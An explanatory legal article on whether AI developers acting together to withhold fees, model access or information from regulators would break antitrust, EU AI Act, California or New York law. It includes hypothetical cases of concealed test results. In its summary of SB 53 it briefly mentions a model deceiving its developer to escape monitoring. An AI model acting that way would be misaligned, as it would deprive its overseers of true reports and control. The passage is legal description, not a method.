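# Industry coordination to obstruct mandated AI oversight

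## The question and the legal ideas behind it

Governments have begun to supervise frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Some of this supervision is voluntary. The rest is mandated oversight, which the law requires whether or not the companies consent. A regulator needs money, access to the models for testing, and information about what the models can do and how developers handle the risks. Much of this has to come from the developers. Industry coordination to obstruct mandated oversight is joint action by developers to withhold what the regulator needs from them. As of December 2026, no court has ruled that AI developers agreed to withhold something they owed a regulator. The relevant law developed in cases about telephone companies, steel-tube makers, engineers and other businesses, and applying it to AI takes some care.

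Suppose three frontier developers each have a new model ready, and their chief executives agree on a call not to let government testers examine the models. Whether they have broken the law depends on whether a law required them to give access, whether they really agreed or only acted alike, whether they refused openly or hid what they were doing, and whether anyone lied.

In the United States, the government's main tester of frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Five large developers voluntarily give it models before release, and Congress has not given the centre permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026). A developer that refused CAISI access would be leaving a voluntary arrangement. If a statute required access, each of the three companies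 would break it by refusing, with or without the call, and their agreement to refuse would be a further problem.

If there had been no call and each company had decided alone, their conduct would look the same from outside, but the main antitrust claim against them would be gone. Openness also matters, because an agency that is openly refused can go to court, ask the legislature for more power or warn the public, but it can do none of these if it is given a weakened copy of the model and believes it is the real one. Federal criminal law has a separate offence for agreements to deceive an agency in this way, conspiracy to defraud the United States, which requires dishonest means but not harm to competition. Lying to an agency can also be an offence by itself, even when the liar had no duty to give testers access.

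### Money, access and information

A developer can cut a regulator's funding by refusing to pay a fee set by statute, which breaches the statute. It can also withdraw a voluntary contribution, such as donated computing time for a public testing institute, and is normally free to do so. Or it can petition the legislature to shrink the agency's budget. Under the US Noerr-Pennington doctrine, genuine petitioning does not violate antitrust law, even when rivals do it together and for selfish ends. A successful campaign to halve an agency's budget could therefore damage oversight far more than one unpaid fee, with much less legal risk to the companies behind it.

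Evaluation access is the access to a model, and to information about it, that an outside body needs to test it. It comes in degrees. CAISI's May 2026 agreements cover testing before release, further assessment afterwards and work in classified settings, according to its announcement, which adds that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. A company could grant some access and still withhold a good deal, for example by offering only the public version of a model, which refuses requests that the testers want to try. Whether the company would then be withholding access it owes depends on how precisely the law, if there is one, describes that access.

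What a government can demand, rather than only request, also changes over time. Tom's Hardware reported in May that the Trump administration was considering mandatory review of models before release. The framework for testing hacking capabilities that the White House completed in August was voluntary, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). If it had been compulsory, refusing the tests could have been unlawful by autumn, even though refusing was lawful in spring.

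Information sharing can also be either required by law or voluntary. California has a statute on the subject, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines its first year. In October 2026 the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes as a voluntary document pointing towards self-regulation. A company that fell short of it would break a public promise but would not be defying mandated oversight. The commitment also shows that rivals can act together publicly, with the government's participation, without obstructing anyone.

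### Lobbying, refusal, concealment and false statement

Lobbying means trying to persuade officials or legislators to change what the government does or requires. In May 2026, the technology trade association CCIA sent comments to the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had asked how they should treat collaboration between competitors. CCIA urged them to affirm that such collaboration does not inherently call for antitrust scrutiny. The inquiry bears directly on AI because several other submissions asked for protection for joint safety work among AI labs, as Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* The agencies can accept or reject these requests.

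Refusal means openly declining to hand something over. Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* (2026). The institute's director acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. British testing is voluntary, so the institute had no legal right to the model, though it would have liked to have it.

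The examples of concealment and false statement have to be hypothetical. Concealment means hiding a fact from an agency while appearing to cooperate. If a statute obliged developers to report every test of a model's ability to break into computer systems, a company would be concealing a fact if it ran eleven tests and reported ten, leaving out the one in which the model got into a simulated bank. If the agency then asked whether there were any other tests and the company answered no, it would be making a false statement. Silence alone is usually unlawful only where there was a duty to speak, so a charge of concealment depends on what the developer had to disclose, whereas a false statement needs no such duty. The categories can also overlap, because a comment letter to an agency that includes an invented figure is both lobbying and a false statement.

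### Agreement and parallel conduct

Antitrust law, which Europeans call competition law, protects competition between firms. Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, which the U.S. Congress passed in 1890, outlaws every "contract, combination in the form of trust or otherwise, or conspiracy" that restrains trade among the states or with foreign nations. Courts have long read this as barring agreements between separate firms only if they restrain trade unreasonably. A violation is a felony, with a maximum fine of $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, who may also face up to ten years in prison.

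Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "agreements between undertakings, decisions by associations of undertakings and concerted practices" that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of preventing, restricting or distorting competition. An undertaking is, roughly, any business. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023) define an agreement as a joint intention to cooperate. In a concerted practice, firms reach no agreement but knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competing. To prove a concerted practice, an enforcer must show contact between the firms, later conduct on the market and a causal link between the two. Trade bodies count as associations of undertakings, so the prohibition also covers their decisions.

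Neither law forbids firms from merely behaving alike. The leading American ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), concerns companies that resisted a statute. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required regional telephone monopolies to share their networks with new competitors. Customers sued the four big incumbents, which they said controlled at least 90 per cent of local telephone service in the 48 contiguous states. They alleged that all four had given the new competitors inferior connections, overcharged them and billed them in ways meant to sabotage their relations with their own customers. They also alleged that the four had stayed out of one another's territories. The customers inferred a conspiracy from this similar behavior, but they named no meeting, date or person in their complaint.

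The Court held that the suit should be dismissed. Even if the companies had flouted the 1996 Act in every way the customers described, the Court saw no reason to infer an agreement, because each company had its own powerful incentive to keep newcomers out. Shared membership of trade associations was not enough to suggest an agreement either. Parallel conduct remains admissible as circumstantial evidence, but a plaintiff must also describe a context that suggests a prior agreement. Both sides accepted that a plaintiff could do this by pointing to complex and unprecedented changes in pricing structure that several competitors made at the very same time, for no other discernible reason. The trial judge had also looked for signs that the companies were acting against their own apparent economic interests, and had found none.

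This reasoning makes a conspiracy among AI developers hard to infer from their behaviour alone. A developer has many reasons of its own to keep testers out, including delay, the risk of leaked trade secrets and the chance of an embarrassing result. Three refusals in the same month would therefore prove little, but they would prove much more if they came on the same morning, in nearly the same words, from companies that each stood to lose government contracts by refusing alone. *Twombly* disposed of a conspiracy claim, so a company that violates a statute on its own still has to answer under that statute.

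Similar refusals may also have a common cause outside the industry. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until US authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (2026). If both companies had then refused the institute access, an observer might have suspected an agreement between them when each was responding to the same government request. Their records differ, however, because the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, as Mint reported.

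An official request differs from a legal command, though. Felstead, writing about US law, argues that firms obeying a binding statute are plainly not conspiring. The European Commission likewise accepts that Article 101 does not apply where national law requires the conduct, but says that encouragement from public authorities is no defence. Under that rule, two developers that received the same official request and then agreed with each other how to respond could not use the request as a defence.

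An agreement also needs at least two independent parties. In *Copperweld Corp. v. Independence Tube Corp.* (1984), a jury found that a steel-tubing company and its wholly owned subsidiary had conspired to hinder a new competitor. It awarded about $2.5 million, which the trial court tripled under antitrust law. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary have a complete unity of interest, so an agreement between them does not combine previously separate economic power. The same applies to the officers of one company. A single firm's conduct falls under section 2 of the Sherman Act, which applies only when the firm monopolises or threatens to.

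So if Google and its subsidiary Google DeepMind decide together to keep a model from testers, section 1 does not apply. The Court expressly left open whether the same is true when the parent owns only part of the subsidiary. This matters for AI because large technology firms hold minority stakes in AI developers. Under the European test, companies form one undertaking when one exercises decisive influence over the other.

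### Conduct condemned outright and conduct judged by its effects

Once an agreement is proved, American courts must still decide whether it is illegal, and much depends on which standard they choose at the start. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up markets, as illegal per se, without asking what harm followed. According to an older FTC speech, the defendants may not offer a business justification either. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, a factual inquiry into market power, market structure and the agreement's actual effect on competition. According to the FTC, this inquiry also covers whether the agreement is reasonably necessary to achieve some benefit for competition.

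Whether courts will apply the per se rule is least predictable for boycotts, which are agreements by several parties to refuse to deal with someone. The FTC advises that any company may refuse on its own, but that an agreement among competitors to refuse may be illegal, especially if together they have market power. Only certain types of boycott are illegal per se. Orrick's *Rethinking Buy-Side Antitrust "Group Boycotts"* (2026), a law firm's note on boycotts by buyers, calls the per se rule for boycotts the most confused area of antitrust doctrine.

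European law similarly distinguishes restrictions of competition "by object" from restrictions "by effect". An agreement restricts competition by object when its content, aims, and legal and economic context show enough harm that an enforcer need not measure its effects. The European Commission interprets this category narrowly. An enforcer may consider the firms' intentions but does not have to prove them. Article 101 also contains an exemption with no counterpart in the American per se rule. A restrictive agreement can qualify if it improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only indispensable restrictions, and does not let the firms eliminate competition in a substantial part of the market.

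Felstead has applied the American categories to a different kind of AI agreement, a joint pause in development for safety. Labs that each decide independently whether to pause face little antitrust risk. If each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor who can trigger a pause, the arrangement is easier to defend than a direct pact but still works like a joint restraint. A formal agreement to stop development risks per se condemnation because it limits output. Good motives may not help, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding endangered public safety.

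His analysis does not apply straightforwardly to the three developers on the call. A pause keeps products off the market, so its harm to competition is easy to see. An agreement to shut out government testers might not change which products are sold, when, or at what price. A plaintiff would have to identify the competition it suppressed. That could be competition over safety, if the companies would otherwise have used independent test results to win customers from each other. A boycott claim would also be difficult because the testers, in this role, are not customers, suppliers or rivals of the companies that turn them away.

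## What AI developers must disclose, open to testing and pay for

The three developers who agreed during a call to keep out government testers would be in quite different legal positions under EU, California, New York and US federal law. The European Commission can order a company to hand over information and to open a model to testing. California can demand reports, but its law gives state officials no right to test anything. From January 2027, New York will demand similar reports and money for the office that reads them. The US federal government needs the developers' consent to examine a model before release.

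### Requests for information in the European Union

The EU AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and which companies can build into many products. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the Act against these providers. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the office has held formal powers over them since 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests for information that month.

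*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and any further information it needs to judge whether the provider is complying. The documents include technical descriptions, copyright policies and summaries of training data. For models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, they also include risk assessments and records of incidents. The request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, which the Commission chooses each time because the Act fixes no standard period. The provider "shall supply the information requested" and may do so through its lawyers, but it remains fully responsible if their answer is wrong or incomplete.

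The Commission can fine a provider that does not answer a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. The request has to warn only of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but *Article 101* of the Act also makes failure to comply a ground for a fine. (Article 101 of the EU treaty, the competition rule, is unrelated.) The Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which a company that received the request and decided to ignore it would struggle to deny.

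The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for ignoring a request, although the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate.

Some requests under the AI Act are optional, which makes it easy to misjudge the mandatory ones. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments from July 2026, gave the AI Office power to ask for information either by "simple request" or by decision. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the statute, shows this choice in a new Article 75a, which covers AI systems, the products that companies build on models. The AI Office supervises a system if the same company or group made both it and the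 underlying model, or if it is part of a very large online platform or search engine. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists several exceptions, including systems for law enforcement and border management.

When the AI Office sends a company a simple request for information, it must say that the company has no obligation to answer. If the company does answer, its answer must be correct and not misleading. According to Mondaq's briefing, the maximum fine for a false answer is €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover. A request by decision is binding. The AI Office can fine a company that defies one, and can add a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover until it complies.

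A developer risks a fine if it ignores an Article 91 request from the AI Office about its model, but it may lawfully leave unanswered a simple request about a chatbot that runs on that model. Article 91 does not divide requests into simple and formal ones, so the Commission needs no further decision to make the request about the model binding.

### Testing, corrective measures and appeals

Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model to check compliance if the information it gathered under Article 91 was insufficient, so withholding documents can lead to a more intrusive inspection. The AI Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks across the Union, without first showing that the documents were insufficient. In either case it consults a board of member states first, and the Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

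The Commission may ask for access through an API (the interface through which other software uses a model) or by further technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted in July, requires its decision requesting access to specify the means, components and conditions, and to set a time limit. The Commission can ask for the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model behaves) and for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the testers do.

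These rules largely address partial access. The provider must ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. A provider would probably be in breach if it offered only the public version of a model when the AI Office needed to test it without its safeguards. A slow connection could also be a breach, because the decision may set minimum standards for speed and capacity. Failure to give access carries the same maximum fine as failure to answer an Article 91 request.

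The Commission may ask a provider to make changes with or without first conducting an evaluation. Under *Article 93*, it can ask the provider to take steps to comply with the Act, to reduce a systemic risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding by decision. A provider that fails to carry out a measure risks the same maximum fine.

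A large developer might mind losing European customers more than paying the fine. The July regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market temporarily, even before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, the Commission must find the matter urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal to admit testers would not meet that requirement on its own, but it could strengthen the Commission's case by leaving the Commission unable to rule out the risk.

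Providers have defences at each stage. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* reproduces the provision that gives them the procedural rights in the EU's general regulation on market surveillance. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The provider may see the documents behind the findings, with protection for other companies' secrets. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A provider that thinks a request is unlawful can therefore contest it openly, which is different from ignoring it or sending a doctored answer.

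### Reports to California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is a transparency statute for frontier developers. It defines these as developers that have trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It imposes heavier duties on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

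SB 53 requires developers to make many of their disclosures public. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

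Developers must send other information privately to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer specifies. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

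The definition of a critical safety incident is narrower than the phrase suggests. A developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights under this statute unless the theft resulted in death or injury, or another part of the definition applied. A model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring would count even if nobody was harmed, but only if it did so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk.

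SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their own safety framework. These bans don't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. In the earlier example, a company ran eleven hacking tests and reported ten. If the tests were part of its assessment of catastrophic risk, the omission could make its transparency report both incomplete and misleading. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years.

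California's SB 53 requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk, including how it uses third parties to assess that risk. This can make a voluntary promise legally binding. The law does not require developers to admit government testers, but if a developer's framework promised to give CAISI, the federal testing centre, every new model before release, a later refusal could breach the law. The developer could change the framework first, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

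A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state attorney general can seek. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.005 per cent of that revenue. The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, though they have some of the same duties.

California protects whistleblowers at frontier developers if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop these employees from reporting a violation of the statute, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. It also may not retaliate against them for reporting. An employee who sues must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment.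 The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

These safety staff would be well placed to uncover an agreement between companies to misreport test results, since the companies could hardly carry it out without them. An engineer outside the safety staff who learned of the agreement would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

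New York's statute resembles California's because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted it to. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's, then compromised with its sponsor, Alex Bores, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports are identical in the two states.

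New York's law differs from California's mostly in timing and enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services. A developer needs that office's agreement to change the three-monthly schedule for risk summaries, whereas a Californian developer can set a different schedule itself. The office may also consider further reporting requirements. The ban on false statements follows California's. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

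The amended act has no whistleblower section, so safety staff in New York will depend on whatever protection general employment law gives them. MultiState notes that the act also lacks the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

Federal action could replace some of these duties. Both states allow their officials to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an equivalent standard for reporting incidents. A developer may then declare that it will follow that standard, and breaks state law if it fails to meet it. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body, or where federal law overrides it, which is called preemption. The AI industry has lobbied over preemption.

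### Who pays for the supervisors

Of the regimes described here, only New York's charges developers a regular fee. The department will divide the cost of administering the act among large frontier developers "in pro rata shares". The New York State Senate bill sets neither a total nor a formula for the shares, which leaves the method to the department. Each large developer must also file a disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts, and renew it at least every two years. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless its statement is current and it has paid its share.

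The sanctions are weaker than that prohibition. After a hearing, the office can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day on a developer that fails to file the statement or to correct false information in it. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company the rule covers. If a developer fails to pay the fee, the office can levy "an amount equal to the assessments owed", which could mean only recovering the debt or, on a stricter reading, making the developer pay twice. The act lists no further penalty for non-payment, though it leaves remedies under other laws in place.

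The fee is therefore the clearest case in which developers could jointly withhold money they owe a regulator. If the office cost $8 million a year and four developers owed $2 million each, one company's refusal would leave a quarter of the budget unfunded. If all four refused, the office would have no funding until it completed its hearings, unless the state covered the cost. Each company would still owe only its own share and any penalty, so the act would punish it no more for refusing jointly than for refusing alone, even though a joint refusal would do more harm.

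California charges developers no comparable fee. In the EU, the new Article 75a lets the AI Office reclaim all its costs, but only from companies that break the rules on the AI systems the Office supervises. Fines for those breaches go into the EU's general budget, so the Office cannot count on them to pay its staff. The provisions on requests, evaluations and fines for general-purpose AI models include no supervisory fee.

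### The federal offer of voluntary testing

The federal government has described in some detail what it wants from developers but does not require them to provide it. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told several agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered after classified tests of their hacking abilities. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. That release may come well before the public one.

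A developer that allowed ten days, or none, would not violate the order. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. This limits what agencies may do under the order, but Congress could still impose such a requirement by statute.

The new voluntary framework came out of a meeting at the White House in early August between officials and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Because the government has kept the rulebook private, outsiders cannot easily check whether a participating company has provided what it agreed to.

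The companies made further promises on 29 September, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two-page accord asks companies to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The auditors report to that committee. As the magazine describes them, none of the four measures includes reporting to a government agency.

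The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". House Speaker Mike Johnson described its commitments as voluntary (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord's text leaves open whether the measures will later become law. Until then, a signatory that dropped its outside auditor would face embarrassment and perhaps political pressure, but no penalty under the accord. If the company had also included the auditor in its published safety framework, California could seek a penalty for dropping it.

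The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. Under *Twombly*, such meetings would not by themselves suggest a conspiracy. But if several signatories later withheld the same thing from a regulator in the same week, an investigator could examine the meetings' dates, participants and perhaps minutes.

Congress could replace these voluntary arrangements with legal duties. The FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act and a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner are all still proposals as of early December 2026, so none of them binds developers. A federal agency with subpoena power can still demand documents from an AI company, as it can from any other business.

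### Refusing a duty and refusing a request

| What the developer is asked for | Source | Binding or voluntary | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about a general-purpose AI model | AI Act, Article 91 | Binding | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Access to a model for evaluation | AI Act, Article 92 | Binding | Same |
| Corrective measures, including withdrawal of a model | AI Act, Article 93 | Binding | Same |
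| Information about an AI system, by simple request | AI Act, Article 75a | Voluntary, but any answer must be correct | None for silence; €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for a false answer |
| Information about an AI system, by decision | AI Act, Article 75a | Binding | Fines, plus up to 5% of average daily income or turnover per day |
| Safety framework, transparency reports, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | SB 53 | Binding | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |
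| Similar documents, incident reports within 72 hours | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Binding | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for large developers only |
| Disclosure statement | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Binding on large developers | $1,000 a day from the office |
| Share of the New York office's costs | RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Binding on large developers | An amount equal to the sum owed |
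| Up to 30 days' federal access before release to trusted partners | June executive order | Voluntary | None |
| Internal controls, outside audit, board oversight | White House accord | Voluntary | None |

Authorities can penalize each company separately for breaching a binding duty. If three developers all ignored Article 91 requests, the Commission could fine each of them without investigating whether they had coordinated. Evidence of an agreement would still be useful, because a company that had promised its rivals not to reply would find it hard to claim that it had overlooked the deadline.

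No federal statute in the United States requires a developer to open its models to testing before release. If the same three developers declined to give the 30 days of access that the June order invites, each refusal would generally be lawful on its own. A refusal could be unlawful if the developer had committed to give access, by contract or in its Californian safety framework, or if it gave officials a false reason for refusing. Otherwise, a case against the three would have to rest on an agreement among them, which is why the law on joint conduct matters most for this kind of testing.

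## Court rulings on joint lobbying and false statements to government

The three developers on the call could agree to campaign together against the testing rules instead of refusing to admit government testers. American antitrust law gives them wide freedom to do so. The Supreme Court defined that freedom and its limits between 1961 and 1993, in cases about railroads, coal, trucking licences, electrical pipes and billboards. The Court has never settled whether companies lose this protection when they knowingly lie to a government agency.

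### The freedom to lobby together

By the 1950s, American railroads were competing with truckers for long-distance freight. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), 41 Pennsylvania truck operators and their trade association sued 24 railroads, an association of railroad presidents and a public relations firm. The railroads had hired the firm to campaign for tighter weight limits and higher taxes on heavy trucks. The firm produced most of the publicity and the railroads paid for it, but it appeared to come from independent citizens and civic groups. *Antitrust and Corruption* (2020), an essay by law professor Tim Wu for the Knight First Amendment Institute, names some of these front groups, including the Save Our Highways Clubs and the New Jersey Tax Study Foundation. The truckers said the campaign had led Pennsylvania's governor to veto a bill allowing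 heavier loads.

The trial judge ruled for the truckers. He found that the railroads had lobbied only to destroy their competitors and had deceived officials about who was behind the material. He said the railroads took "a dramatic fragment of truth" and distorted it by emphasis and repetition, though he did not find that any particular statement was false. He awarded damages to the truckers' association and barred the railroads from publicity against trucking, and an appeals court upheld the ruling.

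The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Hugo Black reasoned that an agreement to seek a law is quite unlike a price-fixing agreement or a boycott, whose participants give up their own freedom to trade or take away someone else's. He added that representative government depends on people telling officials what they want, and that Congress had written the Sherman Act to regulate business rather than politics. The Bill of Rights also protects the right to petition, and the Court would not lightly assume that Congress had meant to invade it.

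The railroads' wish to ruin the truckers therefore made no legal difference. Black observed that governments get much of their information from people who hope to gain from a law, so silencing them would leave officials less well informed. The Court agreed that using front groups fell far short of accepted ethical standards, but held that this was irrelevant under the Sherman Act. The truckers had done much the same by getting other industries to write to legislators without mentioning who had asked them to.

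The campaign may also have driven customers away from the truckers, whatever happened to the bill. The Court treated that loss as an incidental effect of lobbying, because the railroads had not tried to persuade anyone to stop dealing with the truckers. In a remark that gave rise to the sham exception, the Court added that antitrust law could still apply to a campaign that was "a mere sham" to cover direct interference with a competitor's business relationships.

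*Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965) applied the same protection to the lobbying of executive officials. Mining companies had petitioned federal agencies for higher minimum wages to drive out smaller mines, according to Chatom Primary Care's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), an appeal in the vaccine case discussed below. The defendants had also tried to influence coal purchases by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company (Elhauge, *Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity*, 1992). The Court held that joint efforts to influence public officials do not violate antitrust law, even if intended to eliminate competition. Rivals may therefore lobby the government together even when it is a customer.

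Companies have no such protection when one of them exercises government power. Elhauge describes *Continental Ore* (1962), in which Canada had authorised an American company's subsidiary to buy vanadium, a metal used in steel, and allocate it to Canadian industry during wartime. The parent company allegedly had the subsidiary shut a competitor out of the market. The Supreme Court treated this as private commercial activity rather than petitioning.

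### Harassing rivals through agencies and courts

*California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972) was a dispute between two groups of trucking companies. A trucker needed an official licence to work a route, and existing operators could object to a competitor's application. The newer companies alleged that their established rivals had agreed to oppose nearly every application, with or without good grounds. The rivals allegedly set up a fund to pay for this, with monthly contributions in proportion to each company's income, and made sure applicants knew about it.

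The plaintiffs alleged that established truckers automatically objected to competitors' applications, whatever the merits, so that applicants would face cost and delay. The truckers won 21 of 40 cases, according to Elhauge. The Supreme Court held that the right to petition extends to agencies and courts, so companies may jointly oppose a competitor's application. But it also held that this scheme, if proved, would fall within the sham exception, because its purpose was to keep competitors from getting a meaningful hearing.

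Justice William Douglas also wrote in his opinion that misrepresentations are "condoned in the political arena" but "not immunized when used in the adjudicatory process", meaning the process by which a court or agency decides a particular party's case. Justice Potter Stewart noted in a separate opinion that nobody in the case had alleged any misrepresentation. Douglas's remark was therefore not needed to decide the case, and later courts have disagreed about how much weight to give it.

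Douglas did have a precedent in *Walker Process* (1965), where a company had allegedly obtained a patent by telling the Patent Office that it knew of nobody else using the invention, when it knew that the plaintiff was. The Court held that enforcing a patent obtained by fraud could violate the Sherman Act if the plaintiff proved the other elements of the claim. Elhauge notes that the opinion did not mention *Noerr*, which left unclear why the company had no immunity for a successful request to a government office.

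### Packing the vote at a private standards body

The National Fire Protection Association, a private body, publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt into law with little or no change. In 1980 the association was due to vote on whether the code should approve plastic conduit, the tubing that carries wires through walls. Almost all conduit was then steel. The Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how the steel companies stopped the proposal. The appeals court's earlier opinion, *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987), records that a trade association's steel conduit section had met in January to discuss the proposal.

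The steel interests recruited 230 people to join the fire association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic conduit. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, supplied 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. The companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. At the meeting, organisers used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when and how to vote, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel group had not broken its rules, although it had got round them.

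A plastic conduit maker sued Allied, which conceded that it had conspired to keep plastic out of the code. The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. This belief had some scientific basis, since burning plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise building. The jury still found an unreasonable restraint of trade and awarded $3.8 million, which the law triples.

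Allied argued that influencing the code was the most effective way to influence the governments that adopted it. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 7–2. No government had given the association official authority, and some voters had a financial reason to exclude the product. The Court held that immunity depends on the restraint's "source, context, and nature." A company that votes on a private standard in which it has an economic interest has no immunity for the effect the standard itself has in the marketplace, such as when insurers and contractors avoid products outside the code.

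The jury in *Allied Tube* awarded damages only for that private effect, not for sales lost because state and local governments had written the code into law. Even without immunity, the companies had not necessarily broken the law, because the jury still had to weigh the harm to competition against the benefits of setting standards.

### What counts as a sham

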